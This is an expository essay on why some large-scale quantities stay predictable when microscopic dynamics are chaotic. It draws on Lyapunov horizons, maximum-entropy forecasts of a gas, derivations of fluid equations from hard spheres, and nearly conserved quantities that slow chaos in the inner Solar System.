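# Which Large-Scale Quantities Stay Predictable When the Microscopic Dynamics Are Chaotic

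## Chaos, summaries and what counts as a prediction

In a deterministic system, the present state fixes every later state. But in many such systems, called chaotic, small measurement errors grow so fast that a detailed forecast soon becomes worthless, even if the forecaster knows the laws. People still routinely forecast some features of these systems. For example, they can easily guess the temperature of a room a minute from now, although nobody can say where a particular air molecule will be a second from now. The question is which features stay predictable, for how long, and why.

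The *microstate* of a system is its complete state, which for a gas means the position and velocity of every molecule. A *macrovariable* is a quantity computed from the microstate by discarding detail, such as a temperature or a population total. The mapping from microstates to values of the macrovariable is a *coarse-graining*, and it is many-to-one, since vast numbers of molecular arrangements have the same temperature. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, treats coarse-graining as a kind of lossy data compression. Temperature, the simplest case, is essentially the average kinetic energy of the molecules. For N molecules it fluctuates by about one part in √N, which is ten percent for a hundred molecules and about three parts in a trillion for 10²³.

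### Error growth and the horizon formula

*Chaos* here means bounded deterministic motion in which small differences between starting states grow exponentially on average. Requiring the motion to be bounded excludes rules such as x → 1.1x, which also multiplies every difference by a constant factor but whose values grow without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) uses this rule as a counterexample to looser definitions. In a bounded chaotic system, trajectories have to stretch apart and then fold back. Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on a precise definition of chaos, and every candidate in the encyclopedia's list has counterexamples. The definition used here is close to what most scientists use.

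The *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which a small error grows or shrinks in a given direction. A system with many variables has many exponents, but the largest soon dominates, because almost any error has some component along the fastest-growing direction. An initial error δ₀ therefore becomes roughly δ₀e^(λt) after a time t. Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of size Δ. The forecast fails at the time T when δ₀e^(λT) = Δ, and taking logarithms gives

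T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

*Predictability*, a long review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, points out that T depends only weakly on the two errors. It is set almost entirely by the *Lyapunov time* 1/λ. Making a measurement ten times more accurate adds about 2.3 Lyapunov times to the forecast, however good the instrument already was.

The doubling map is a simple example. It doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part (x → 2x mod 1). Starting from 0.37, the sequence runs 0.74, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that has just crossed the point, so 0.1011… becomes 0.011… and then 0.11…. Someone who knows the first 50 binary digits of x loses one at every step and has none left after 50. The formula gives the same horizon of 50 steps, since errors double at each step (λ = ln 2), δ₀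 = 2⁻⁵⁰ and Δ = 1. Measuring x a thousand times more precisely adds about ten digits (2¹⁰ is 1,024) and so about ten steps. If a computer fills in the unknown digits with zeros, its sequence reaches exactly 0 after 50 steps and stays there, while the true sequence keeps changing.

The doubling map has no outside forcing or internal correction, yet the long-run share of time it spends in each part of its range is easy to forecast. The share of steps that x spends in the lower half of the range is the share of zeros among its binary digits, which is one half for almost every number. The share it spends in the lowest quarter is the share of places where two zeros come in a row, which is one quarter for almost every number. In general, the long-run share of time in any interval equals the interval's length, for all starting points outside a set of total length zero. One exception is 1/3, which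 goes to 2/3 and back forever. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, uses the term "physical measure" for a distribution that the long-run time shares match in this way from almost every starting point.

### Where the formula misleads

The Lyapunov exponent is an average over infinite time for infinitely small errors, but real forecasts cover finite times and have finite errors. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an error grows by factors of 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 over five steps. The total growth is a factor of 32, an average doubling per step, even though the error shrinks on the third step. Such variation matters much more in some cases than in others. For Lorenz's equations, a three-variable model of a convecting fluid, Boffetta and colleagues found that errors at the usual setting reached the tolerance after 10.8 time units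 on average, with a variance of 3.1. At a more erratic setting, the average was 8.2 and the variance 19.8, which makes the average a poor guide to how long any single forecast will stay within the tolerance.

The formula can mislead even more for macrovariables, because the largest exponent may come from a part of the system that barely affects the quantity of interest. The same review works through a model in which a chaotic variable pushes a regular rotation with strength ε, much as a small asteroid tugs on two planets. A weak enough push leaves the rotation almost undisturbed. But the combined system has an exponent of about ln 2, so a naive use of the formula gives the rotation a short horizon that does not depend on ε. In fact, the error in the chaotic variable soon reaches its maximum size and stops growing. From then on the chaotic variable acts on the rotation like random noise, and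 the error in the rotation grows only as ε√t. With the review's values of ε = 10⁻⁵ and an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰, the chaotic variable becomes unpredictable after about 33 steps, while the rotation stays predictable for roughly ten billion steps.

One repair is to let the growth rate depend on the size of the error. The time an error of size δ takes to grow by a fixed factor, such as two, gives a rate λ(δ). *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces the horizon formula with the integral of d(ln δ)/λ(δ) from the initial error up to the tolerance. If λ(δ) is constant, the integral reduces to the original formula. Usually λ(δ) falls as errors grow, so the horizon is longer than the original formula gives.

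### Value, distribution and response

"Predicting" a quantity can mean forecasting its value at a given time, the distribution of its values, or how that distribution will respond to an external change. For the doubling map, we can forecast the distribution any number of steps ahead, even though we cannot forecast the value after 50 steps.

A model can match a system's long-run distribution and still mispredict how that distribution responds to a small change. The doubling map and the tripling map, x → 3x mod 1, both spend equal time in equal intervals, so their long-run histograms are the same. Suppose the same small push, 0.01 × sin(4πx), is added at every step of each map. The doubling map then spends about 6 percent less time near 0 and 6 percent more near one half. To the same order of accuracy, the tripling map's distribution is unchanged.

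Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, argues that neural networks trained to imitate the climate often reproduce its long-run statistics but respond wrongly to outside changes. Falasca cites an experiment in which Van Loon and colleagues altered sea surface temperatures region by region in an emulator called ACE2 and got a quantitatively wrong change in the Earth's radiation. Falasca proposes testing emulators by nudging one variable slightly, averaging over many runs, and dividing the change in the average by the size of the nudge. In a simplified model, a network given every variable passed this test. When the network was given only some of the variables, success depended on which ones the modeller had kept and on how the model represented the rest. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) likewise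 tests an emulator's long-run distribution and its response to large pushes separately.

A forecast should also be more accurate than the *baseline forecast*, which is the one a person can make from long-run statistics without knowing the current state. For the doubling map, the baseline is "equally likely to be anywhere". For tomorrow's temperature, it is the usual range for the time of year. The *prediction horizon* is the time after which a forecast does no better than the baseline. The horizon formula estimates this time when Δ is about as large as the variable's ordinary spread.

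Without the baseline, predictable macrovariables would be trivial to find. A macrovariable that assigns the number 7 to every microstate can be forecast forever, but the forecast is useless because the baseline does equally well and a constant cannot distinguish one state from another. The long-run time shares of the doubling map are a less contrived example. They are informative about the rule, but they are the same for almost every starting point, so they carry no information about this particular x.

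### Closure is not predictability

Some macrovariables have *closure*, meaning that their present values predict their own future as well as the microstate would. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, express this by comparing two procedures. One can run the detailed law forward for a while and then coarse-grain, or coarse-grain first and then run the large-scale law forward for the same time. The large-scale law is closed if both procedures always give the same large-scale state. Carroll and Parola stress that closure is special, since discarding information generally ruins prediction, and that in practice it often holds only approximately and within a limited range.

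In the doubling map, closure fails completely if we keep only the first binary digit of x, because the next first digit is the current second digit, which we have discarded. If we instead drop the first digit and keep the rest, the shortened number y follows an exact closed law, y → 2y mod 1. But y is exactly as chaotic as x, so even an exact closed law can have a short prediction horizon.

The same thing happens in large populations. In "globally coupled maps", each of N units follows a chaotic rule and is also affected by the average of all the others. *Collective Chaos* describes populations whose average follows a simple chaotic law, with an exponent much smaller than that of the microscopic motion. For one such population, Boffetta and colleagues report exponents of about 0.17 for the microscopic motion and 0.007 for the average, so the average stays predictable about 24 times as long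 for the same ratio of tolerance to initial error. Errors grow at this slower rate only when they are well above 1/√N. The slower growth was barely visible with ten thousand units and clear with ten million. Boffetta and colleagues compare this to a fluid, whose molecules have an exponent of around 10¹¹ per second while the flow may be regular, or chaotic with a much smaller exponent.

Large-scale chaos can also be absent even when every unit is chaotic. In *Observable Lyapunov Exponents for Globally Coupled Maps in the Mean-Field Limit*, Ahmad and Tanzi (2026) define an observable's exponent as the rate at which a tiny difference between two starting states grows or shrinks in that observable's value. They consider weakly coupled units that each stretch distances everywhere, as the doubling map does. They prove that if the population starts close enough to its stationary distribution, the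 exponent of the population average is negative, so differences in the average die out.

The proof takes the number of units to infinity before taking time to infinity, and the order of these limits matters. Ahmad and Tanzi also show that, for a simple class of finite systems, a typical observable has the full microscopic exponent. The average of a real, finite population still fluctuates slightly, and we shouldn't expect to forecast those fluctuations any further ahead than the units themselves.

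An observable can also be defined so that the fastest-growing error does not affect it. In their example, two numbers evolve by (x₁, x₂) → (2x₁ + x₂, 3x₂), again keeping only the fractional parts. An equal error in both numbers triples at every step but cancels from the difference x₂ − x₁. The difference follows the doubling map, because 3x₂ − (2x₁ + x₂) = 2(x₂ − x₁), so it is closed but still chaotic.

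### Mixing, noise and ignorance

In a *mixing* system, any initial uncertainty spreads over all accessible states, as a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water. More exactly, for any two regions A and B of the state space, the probability that the state is now in B, given that it was once in A, approaches the unconditional probability of B as the time between the two grows. Every forecast therefore approaches the baseline forecast. The doubling map mixes quickly, stretching an interval of length 2⁻¹⁰ over the whole range in ten steps.

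Werndl proposes to define chaos as mixing, but mixing and exponential error growth don't always occur together. Some mixing systems have no positive Lyapunov exponent. In other systems, the state appears to move at random within each of several regions but visits the regions in a fixed cycle, so knowing the present region is enough to predict every later one. Such a system is not mixing, and the label of the region is a macrovariable that stays predictable indefinitely. (Werndl offers a broader definition for people who want to call this chaos too.) Mixing matters more than the exponent for whether summaries stay predictable, because it determines whether any information about the initial state remains in the long run, while the exponent measures how fast detail is lost. The researcher John Wentworth's claim that chaos produces abstractions starts from this loss of detail.

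Outside noise differs from chaos because random pushes can spoil the forecast of a system whose own errors shrink. What counts as noise depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The reduced climate models that Falasca favours treat fast, small-scale motions as noise acting on the slow variables, though a fuller set of equations would include those motions as part of the system. Ignorance differs from both chaos and noise. Someone who has never looked at the clock in the next room can't predict its reading, but after a single look they can. With the doubling map, even a very precise measurement allows prediction for only a few dozen steps.

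### Whether order above disorder is special to chaos

The combination of large-scale order and small-scale unpredictability can seem distinctive of chaos. The philosopher Peter Smith argued in 1998 that growing errors were already familiar, and that what was new was their combination with tight confinement by an attractor, a small region of state space onto which trajectories converge. We can be sure that the system will end up on the attractor, but not where on it.

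Werndl rejects this for two reasons. Many chaotic systems have no attractor, including all those that preserve volume in their state space, as isolated mechanical systems do. And some systems that are not chaotic show the same combination. For example, points inside a disc in the plane might circle its centre for ever, while points outside are drawn in towards that motion. If the speed of circling varies with the distance from the centre, neighbouring points slowly drift out of step. An observer can then forecast confidently that the state will end up in or near the disc, but cannot forecast for all time where on its circle it will be.

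The point about missing attractors counts only against Smith's sense of large-scale predictability; a gas has no attractor in this sense, yet its temperature is perfectly predictable. Werndl grants that there are other senses but reports knowing of none that distinguishes chaotic systems from others. The disc example seems enough to support the argument. On Werndl's account, the new feature of chaos is that everything sufficiently far in the past becomes practically irrelevant for predicting any event to any chosen precision. "Sufficiently far" may mean a long time, since mixing has no guaranteed speed. The irrelevance also holds only within the region where the mixing takes place, so knowing which region the system is in can remain useful. If Werndl is right, chaos explains why detail is lost but not why any particular summary remains, so each surviving macrovariable needs its own explanation.

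There are six such explanations. Under *conservation*, the system's own dynamics never change the quantity, as with the energy of an isolated gas. Under *slow drift*, the quantity changes far more slowly than the rest of the system. *Averaging* cancels independent fluctuations when many parts add up. *Error correction* detects departures from a stored discrete value and restores it. *Homeostasis* uses feedback to hold a quantity near a set value despite disturbances, as a body does with its temperature. In *steering*, an agent's repeated actions bring about the same outcome from many starting points.

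## A gas in a box: conserved quantities

In a sealed, insulated box of air, a few numbers that describe the whole gas stay predictable, even though almost everything about the individual molecules soon becomes unpredictable. A simple model treats the molecules as hard, perfectly elastic balls that fly in straight lines between collisions. Simple geometry then shows how fast a forecast of one molecule fails.

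### Losing a molecule's direction

A row of billiard balls of radius R has neighbouring centres a distance L apart. A player shoots the first ball along the row with a small angular error Δθ. When it reaches the second ball, it is off the line by about LΔθ. The collision pushes the second ball along the line joining the two centres, which are 2R apart at contact, so the second ball has an angular error of about LΔθ/2R. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by about L/2R, and after n collisions it is about (L/2R)ⁿΔθ. For small errors the exact factor is L/2R − 1, but the difference hardly matters when the gaps are much wider than the balls. Glancing collisions amplify errors even more than these nearly head-on ones.

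At room temperature and atmospheric pressure, a molecule of air has an effective diameter of about 0.37 nanometres and travels about 67 nanometres between collisions, so the factor L/2R is about 180. The time between collisions is about 0.14 nanoseconds. Suppose we know a molecule's direction to within 10⁻¹⁰ radians, accurate enough to hit a target on the Moon to within 4 centimetres. The error reaches a full radian after ln(10¹⁰)/ln 180 ≈ 4.4 collisions, so after the fifth collision, less than a nanosecond from the start, we no longer know the direction. An initial error of 10⁻²⁰ radians grows this large by the ninth collision, and an error of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ by the 45th, after about six nanoseconds. Real molecules are even less predictable, because quantum mechanics rules out starting values anywhere near this precise.

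The total energy of the gas, by contrast, stays predictable. Two colliding molecules exchange energy, but their combined energy stays the same, so a forecaster who knows the total to within one percent at the start still knows it to within one percent after any number of collisions.

### Wentworth's argument that chaos induces abstractions

John Wentworth bases an account of abstraction on this contrast, and he starts with a puzzle. The laws of motion are deterministic and reversible, so the gas's motion cannot destroy information. Yet even a very precise measurement of the initial state soon becomes almost useless for predicting where the balls will be.

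Wentworth answers in terms of digits. As in the doubling map, digits too far back to have been measured come to affect the visible motion. Collisions mix the known digits with the unknown ones, whereas doubling deletes the known digits. The forecaster then knows a lot about combinations of early and late digits but very little about either alone. Wentworth compares this to two coins flipped in secret. Someone who learns only that they landed the same way knows something about the pair, but not whether either coin shows heads.

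The total energy stays predictable despite the mixing because collisions never change it. The number of molecules and the volume also stay predictable, because the box is sealed and rigid. Wentworth concludes that these three numbers contain everything useful for forecasting the gas in the far future. In the ordinary theory of ideal gases, the same three numbers determine temperature and pressure. Total momentum isn't one of the three because the walls change it by pushing on the gas.

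Wentworth thinks most dynamical systems, like the gas, conserve a few quantities by default while chaos makes the rest unpredictable, so a short summary is enough for predictions about the distant future. The argument doesn't establish how short the summary would be. One that dropped only ten million of the roughly 10²⁴ variables in a box of gas would still be too long to be useful, and Wentworth leaves the actual size as an empirical question.

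### The maximum-entropy forecast

A forecaster who knows only the energy, number and volume still needs a way to assign probabilities to everything else. The usual choice is the *maximum-entropy distribution*, which has the largest entropy of all the distributions that agree with what the forecaster knows. Any other choice would assume information that the forecaster doesn't have. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of state i. It is zero when one state is certain and largest when all states are equally likely.

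The physicist E. T. Jaynes turned this into a general rule of inference in 1957 and later illustrated it with a die. Suppose we know only that a long series of throws averaged 4.5, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Maximising the entropy given that average makes each number about 1.45 times as likely as the number before it, so the probabilities rise from 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six.

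The same calculation works for a gas with a known average energy. The probability of a microstate with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so each extra unit of energy lowers the probability by the same factor. Each component of a molecule's velocity then follows a bell curve, and the molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the box. If the forecaster knows the energy exactly, the rule makes all microstates with that energy equally likely. For a large gas, knowing the exact energy gives practically the same forecasts as knowing only the average.

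This distribution barely helps locate any one molecule, but it gives very accurate predictions for the gas as a whole. With 10²² molecules, the share in the left half of the box is one half, give or take about five parts in a trillion.

Jaynes also used the rule to explain why macroscopic prediction is possible. If experimenters control a few large-scale quantities and get the same result every time, those quantities must be enough to predict it, because the molecular details must have differed from run to run and so can't have affected the result. If a maximum-entropy forecast of the result then fails, the forecaster has either left out a quantity that matters or used the wrong list of possible states.

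One objection, which seems right, is that a forecaster's ignorance can't affect what a gas does. This limits what the rule can explain. A forecaster can maximise entropy to work out what to expect given what they know, but the motion of the molecules determines whether other details of the initial state remain relevant. The forecaster must also first decide which states count as equally likely. For a gas, the natural choice is to give equal probability to equal volumes in the space of positions and velocities, because the motion preserves those volumes.

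### What growing errors leave out

Wentworth quickly goes from growing errors to lost information. That step requires mixing, which chaos alone does not guarantee. Suppose we divide the box with an airtight partition. The molecules on each side are as chaotic as before, but the number of them on the left never changes, and a forecaster who knows only the three totals for the whole box can't calculate that number.

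Wentworth could reply that the number on the left is one more conserved quantity and belongs in the summary. That is fair, but then we have to find the list by studying the particular system, since a large Lyapunov exponent doesn't reveal it. Balls of equal mass that move along a single line are an extreme case, though not a chaotic one. They swap velocities whenever they collide, so the complete set of velocities lasts forever and the bell curve never appears unless it was there at the start. Ordinary gases are much better behaved. Yakov Sinai proved in 1970 that two hard discs in a periodic box do mix, and mathematicians later extended the work to larger numbers of balls. (In a periodic box, a ball that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side. With no walls to change it, total momentum is conserved there too.)

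The three totals are also not enough before the gas reaches equilibrium. If someone heats one end of the box, a forecaster needs to know where the heat is, and that information stays useful for a very long time by molecular standards. *Derivation of the Boltzmann Equation from Hard-Sphere Dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) traces the reason to *collision invariants*, functions of velocity whose sum over two colliding molecules doesn't change in the collision. The only ones are the constant 1 (which counts molecules), the components of the velocity, the squared speed, and combinations of these.

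Collisions within a small region of the gas can't change the number of molecules there, their total momentum or their total energy, but they can quickly change anything else about the velocities. For example, if the molecules are moving faster from side to side than up and down, a few collisions remove most of the difference in about a nanosecond. The number, momentum and energy change only when something carries them across the region's boundary or an outside force acts on the gas inside. The local density, flow and temperature are therefore slow variables, even though only the totals for the whole box are conserved.

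Heat spreads slowly through still air because the molecules that carry it keep changing direction. The time it takes grows as the square of the distance. In a box of length ℓ, a temperature difference between the ends falls to about a third in a time ℓ²/(π²D), where D is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second for air. This gives about 5 milliseconds for a one-millimetre box and about 80 minutes for a one-metre box. In those 80 minutes, each molecule collides some 30 trillion times. (In practice, air currents usually speed things up, and pressure differences even out much faster, at roughly the speed of sound.)

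In one of Wentworth's examples, two people talk, and chaos in the air between them destroys the details of molecular motion, but the larger vibrations get through. Those vibrations are changes in local density, flow and temperature. A listener who knew only the three totals for the room could not tell one sentence from another.

The local variables also show roughly how long a summary needs to be. If we divide a cubic metre of air into one-centimetre cells and record the density, temperature and three components of the flow in each, we get five million numbers, and after the gas settles down, three are enough. Recording the positions and velocities of all the molecules would take about 10²⁶ numbers.

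### From hard spheres to fluid equations

Physicists have long used equations that predict future density, flow and temperature from their current values. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a mathematical derivation of such equations from the motion of atoms, as part of the sixth problem on his list of unsolved problems. *Hilbert's Sixth Problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) gives one for hard spheres in a two- or three-dimensional periodic box. The derivation goes through Boltzmann's equation of 1872.

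Boltzmann's equation describes a function f(t, x, v), the density of molecules at time t with position x and velocity v. This density changes as molecules drift through space and as collisions change their velocities. To calculate the collision rate, Boltzmann multiplied the densities of molecules at the two incoming velocities, which is correct only if molecules about to collide are statistically independent. (Physicists call this assumption "molecular chaos", but it is different from the exponential growth of errors.) Without assuming independence, there is no exact equation involving f alone, because the equation for f contains the joint density of pairs of molecules, whose equation contains the density of triples, and so on.

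Collisions can undermine this independence, because two molecules that have just collided have related velocities. This matters little unless the two meet again, directly or through a chain of other molecules. In 1975, Oscar Lanford proved that such repeat encounters are negligible in a dilute gas, but only for a small fraction of the average time between collisions. In air, that is well under a nanosecond. The proof is limited to short times because it adds up all the possible collision histories, and the sum stops converging at longer times.

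Deng and colleagues get past this limit by dividing a long time into short intervals. As Bodineau and colleagues explain, the proof treats most molecules at the start of each interval as independent, with a density close to Boltzmann's solution. It traces earlier collisions only for the small groups whose histories are linked. Linked histories contain loops, in which molecules meet again, and this requires unlikely coincidences of position and velocity. Much of the proof shows that these coincidences are rare enough to offset the huge number of possible histories. The result holds for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a suitably well-behaved solution.

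The derivation of fluid equations from Boltzmann's equation relies on earlier work by other mathematicians. As collisions become more frequent, the distribution of velocities at each place approaches a bell curve centred on the local flow velocity, with a width that depends on the local temperature. This is again the maximum-entropy distribution, but with density, momentum and energy that can vary from place to place. Deng and colleagues show that the density, flow and temperature then follow the compressible Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. For a gas very close to equilibrium, followed over longer times, they obtain the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, which include viscosity and heat conduction.

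### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies in the limit where the number of spheres N goes to infinity and their diameter ε goes to zero. In three dimensions, the product α = Nε² stays fixed at first, which keeps the collision rate fixed. Halving the diameter then requires four times as many spheres and halves their combined volume, so the fraction of the box they fill goes to zero. Air is reasonably close to this limit, since its molecules occupy less than a thousandth of the space, but water is too dense. Bodineau and colleagues write that a direct derivation for dense fluids is "far from being understood". The full results for dense systems are for models with random noise added to the motion.

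After this limit, α goes to infinity, which makes the distance between collisions tiny compared with the box. Deng and colleagues also allow the two limits to happen together, provided that α grows slowly enough to stay well below √(ln|ln ε|). For a cubic metre of air, measured in metres, α is about 3 million and √(ln|ln ε|) is about 1.8. To raise the second number to 10, the diameter would need about 10⁴³ zeros after the decimal point. The theorem therefore puts no useful bound on the error for a real box of air. It proves that the fluid equations follow from mechanics in a limit, and experience with real gases suggests that they become accurate far sooner than the proof guarantees.

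The theorem assumes a random initial state in which each sphere's position and velocity are drawn independently from a smooth distribution, except that spheres can't overlap. Its conclusion holds with a probability that approaches one, so exceptions are possible. Josef Loschmidt pointed to an important kind in 1876. If a gas with one hot end evens out and every velocity is then exactly reversed, the molecules retrace their paths and the heat gathers at one end again, which Boltzmann's equation would never predict. The reversed state looks ordinary, but it contains delicate correlations between molecules that independent draws almost never produce.

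The fluid equations must also have a smooth solution for the whole period. Bodineau and colleagues note that shock waves violate this condition. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an AI-generated proof that Navier–Stokes flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that an initially smooth solution breaks down. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that singularities can form in both the Euler and the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. A solution that starts smooth may therefore not stay smooth, and once it breaks down, the theorem no longer guarantees that the fluid equations describe the molecules.

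Hard spheres are also a simplification of real molecules. *Long Time Derivation of the Boltzmann Equation from Dynamics of Short-Range Potentials* (Deng, Jiang and Wu, November 2026) extends the Boltzmann step to particles that repel each other at short range. Such collisions take time, so a third particle can arrive before the first two have separated. A small group can also collide an unlimited number of times in a short period, which hard spheres in open space can't do. The proof treats each of these complicated interactions as a single event and ignores most of its details. It covers a gas in open space and derives Boltzmann's equation, but not the equations of a fluid. The paper also describes a proof that OpenAI released in October 2026, which allows partly attractive forces, like those between real molecules, but doesn't give a rate of convergence. Bodineau and colleagues regard the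 problem as fully open for forces with no cut-off distance.

### A closed law can still describe turbulence

These results show how closure can arise from molecular motion. In the limit, for almost all random starts, the fluid equations give the same density, flow and temperature as following every sphere. The discarded information remains in correlations among molecules that have almost no effect on later densities. This gives a more precise version of Wentworth's idea that known and unknown digits mix, although the proof relies on repeat encounters being rare in a dilute gas, not on errors growing exponentially.

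The closed law can itself be chaotic, since the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations describe turbulent flow. Small errors in the local density, flow and temperature can then spoil a detailed forecast, as happens with the weather. In a sealed, insulated box, a forecaster would still know the total energy as accurately as at the start.

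## Planetary orbits: quantities that drift slowly

The Solar System conserves its total energy and angular momentum, but these totals hardly restrict the four inner planets. The giant planets are so much heavier that a slight change in their orbits could alter Mercury's enough to make it collide with Venus. The inner planets also move chaotically, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. Even so, Mercury has only about a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic orbit in the next 5 billion years, or about a thousand Lyapunov times.

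### A fifteen-metre error

According to *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012), an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows tenfold every 10 million years. It reaches 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres after 100 million. The latter is the Earth's distance from the Sun, so by then astronomers can no longer predict which side of the Sun the Earth will be on. Reducing the initial error to 1.5 millimetres would delay this by only 40 million years.

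The astronomer can still predict the size of the orbit. In the 1770s, Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that, to a good approximation, the planets' pulls on each other cause no lasting change in an orbit's semi-major axis. This is half the orbit's longest diameter, and it sets the planet's average distance from the Sun and the length of its year. In 100 million years, the Earth will still be about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, and its year will be about as long as it is now.

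Earth's orbit will also still be nearly circular. Its eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as an ellipse becomes more elongated, is now about 0.017. In *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, Kaib and Raymond (2025) note that Earth's eccentricity almost never reaches 0.2 in simulations of an isolated Solar System. Even at 0.2, the orbit's shortest diameter would be only 2 percent less than its longest.

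### Phases and actions

A *phase* is an angle that gives an orbit's place in a cycle, such as the planet's position along its orbit or the direction the ellipse points. An *action* measures the orbit's size, shape or tilt. In the example, the astronomer can no longer predict the phases but still has rough values for the actions.

Laplace and Joseph-Louis Lagrange averaged over the planets' individual trips around the Sun to get a simple theory of how their orbits change shape. In this theory, each orbit's changes are a sum of regular patterns, called modes. As *Theory of Secular Chaos and Mercury's Orbit* (2010) explains, each mode has a constant amplitude and a longitude that turns at a steady rate. A mode's action is essentially its amplitude squared, and its phase is the longitude.

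The real planets also give the actions small pushes, whose direction depends on the phases. Suppose a push has strength ε sin(νt), where ν is the rate at which some combination of phases turns. The total change it causes in an action never exceeds 2ε/ν, because the push keeps reversing. If ν is close to zero, which is called a *resonance*, the push keeps the same direction for a long time and its effects build up.

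Near a resonance, the equations resemble those of a pendulum. If two pendulums each have almost exactly the energy needed to reach the top, one can tip over while the other falls back. They are soon far apart, although their energies are still nearly equal. In the inner Solar System, several resonances interact and keep bringing the phases back to points like this unstable balance at the top. Errors therefore grow mainly in the phases, while the actions change much less.

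This explains why the actions stay predictable for longer than the phases, but not why they do so for a thousand Lyapunov times. In *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023) consider the general argument too vague to account for the actual numbers. By rough estimates, the actions could drift far enough to destabilise Mercury in hundreds of millions of years, so a 1 percent risk of instability over 5 billion years still seems surprisingly low.

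### A hundredfold range of Lyapunov exponents

Mogavero and colleagues used an averaged model that replaces each planet with a ring along its orbit, with more mass where the planet moves more slowly. The semi-major axes are fixed, but each inner ring can change its eccentricity, the direction it points, its tilt, and the direction of that tilt. This gives each planet two degrees of freedom, each with one action and one phase, so the four inner planets have eight degrees of freedom and 16 variables. The outer planets follow a regular schedule calculated in advance.

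A full simulation of the planets over 5 billion years takes about a month, but a simplified version of the ring model takes a few minutes. Mogavero and colleagues could therefore calculate all the Lyapunov exponents, not just the largest, for 150 stable solutions with very similar starting points. The model has eight positive exponents and eight matching negative ones. The inverses of the positive exponents range from about 5 million to about 500 million years.

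An exactly conserved quantity would produce a pair of zero exponents. The model has no such pair, as expected, because the outer planets keep disturbing the inner ones. But its smallest exponents are close enough to zero to suggest that some quantities are nearly conserved. The researchers couldn't identify those quantities from the exponents, so they looked for them in the resonances.

### Three approximate symmetries

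The inner planets' ellipses slowly turn forwards, at rates written g₁ to g₄ for the modes dominated by Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars. The directions of their tilts turn backwards, at rates s₁ to s₄. The strongest resonance is g₃ − g₄ − s₃ + s₄. In the simplest theory, this is 17.4 − 18.1 + 18.8 − 17.7 = 0.4 arcseconds per year (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). An angle changing at this rate takes about 3 million years to complete a turn, so the push has time to build up. The combination 2g₁ − 2s₁ is about 22 arcseconds per year, which completes a turn in less than 60,000 years, so its pushes cancel.

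The coefficients in a resonance also show how much each action changes relative to the others. When the strongest resonance raises the Earth's eccentricity action by one unit, it lowers Mars's eccentricity action and the Earth's inclination action by one unit each, and raises Mars's inclination action by one unit. The sum of the inclination actions therefore stays the same.

Mogavero and colleagues ranked the resonances along one 5-billion-year solution and found that the 30 strongest share three symmetries. Each symmetry implies a quantity that none of these resonances can change:

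- The sum of the four inclination actions. In all 30 resonances, the coefficients of s₁ to s₄ add up to zero, so one orbit can tilt more only if others tilt less. The corresponding symmetry is that turning all four inclination phases by the same angle leaves the resonances unaffected.
- An energy-like quantity. The only outer-planet rate in the 30 resonances is g₅, which belongs mainly to Jupiter. In a frame that turns at this rate, about once every 300,000 years, the outer planets' influence through these resonances is constant, and so is the energy calculated in that frame.
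- The eccentricity actions of the Earth and Mars minus their inclination actions. For example, the resonance g₁ − g₃ + s₂ − s₃ changes the Earth's two actions by equal amounts, so their difference stays the same. (The paper uses an equivalent combination that also includes the total inclination.)

The last of these is hard to spot by eye, and the researchers found it using linear algebra. Its survival is surprising because a dozen unrelated resonances would normally break every such symmetry in a system with eight actions.

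Actions can't be negative, so a fixed total inclination limits how far any one orbit can tilt. In the simplest theory, combining this constraint with the energy-like quantity limits the eccentricities too. These limits hold only as well as the symmetries do, and weaker resonances break the symmetries. The strongest symmetry-breaking resonances involve Saturn and Uranus and are about 18 times narrower than the strongest resonance overall. Their widths roughly match the three smallest Lyapunov exponents.

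Mogavero and colleagues tested whether these slow variables protect the planets by removing every outer-planet influence except Jupiter's g₅ from the resonance terms. The largest Lyapunov exponents barely changed, but the smallest fell sharply and the slow variables drifted much less. The time until Mercury had a 1 percent chance of instability rose from 5 billion years to about 20 billion in one version of the model, and from 15 billion to more than 100 billion in a less detailed version.

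Errors in the phases grow at nearly the same rate in the altered and unaltered models, but Mercury's orbit stays stable several times longer in one than in the other. A single Lyapunov time is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long the Earth's position along its orbit can be predicted, but it is far too short for the total inclination.

### Finding the slow variables statistically

Mogavero and colleagues also searched for slow variables without using the list of resonances. They recorded the eight actions along simulated orbits, smoothed out changes faster than about a million years, and applied *principal component analysis*. This technique finds independent combinations of variables and ranks them by how much they vary. Researchers usually use it to find the combinations that vary most, but Mogavero and colleagues looked for the three that varied least.

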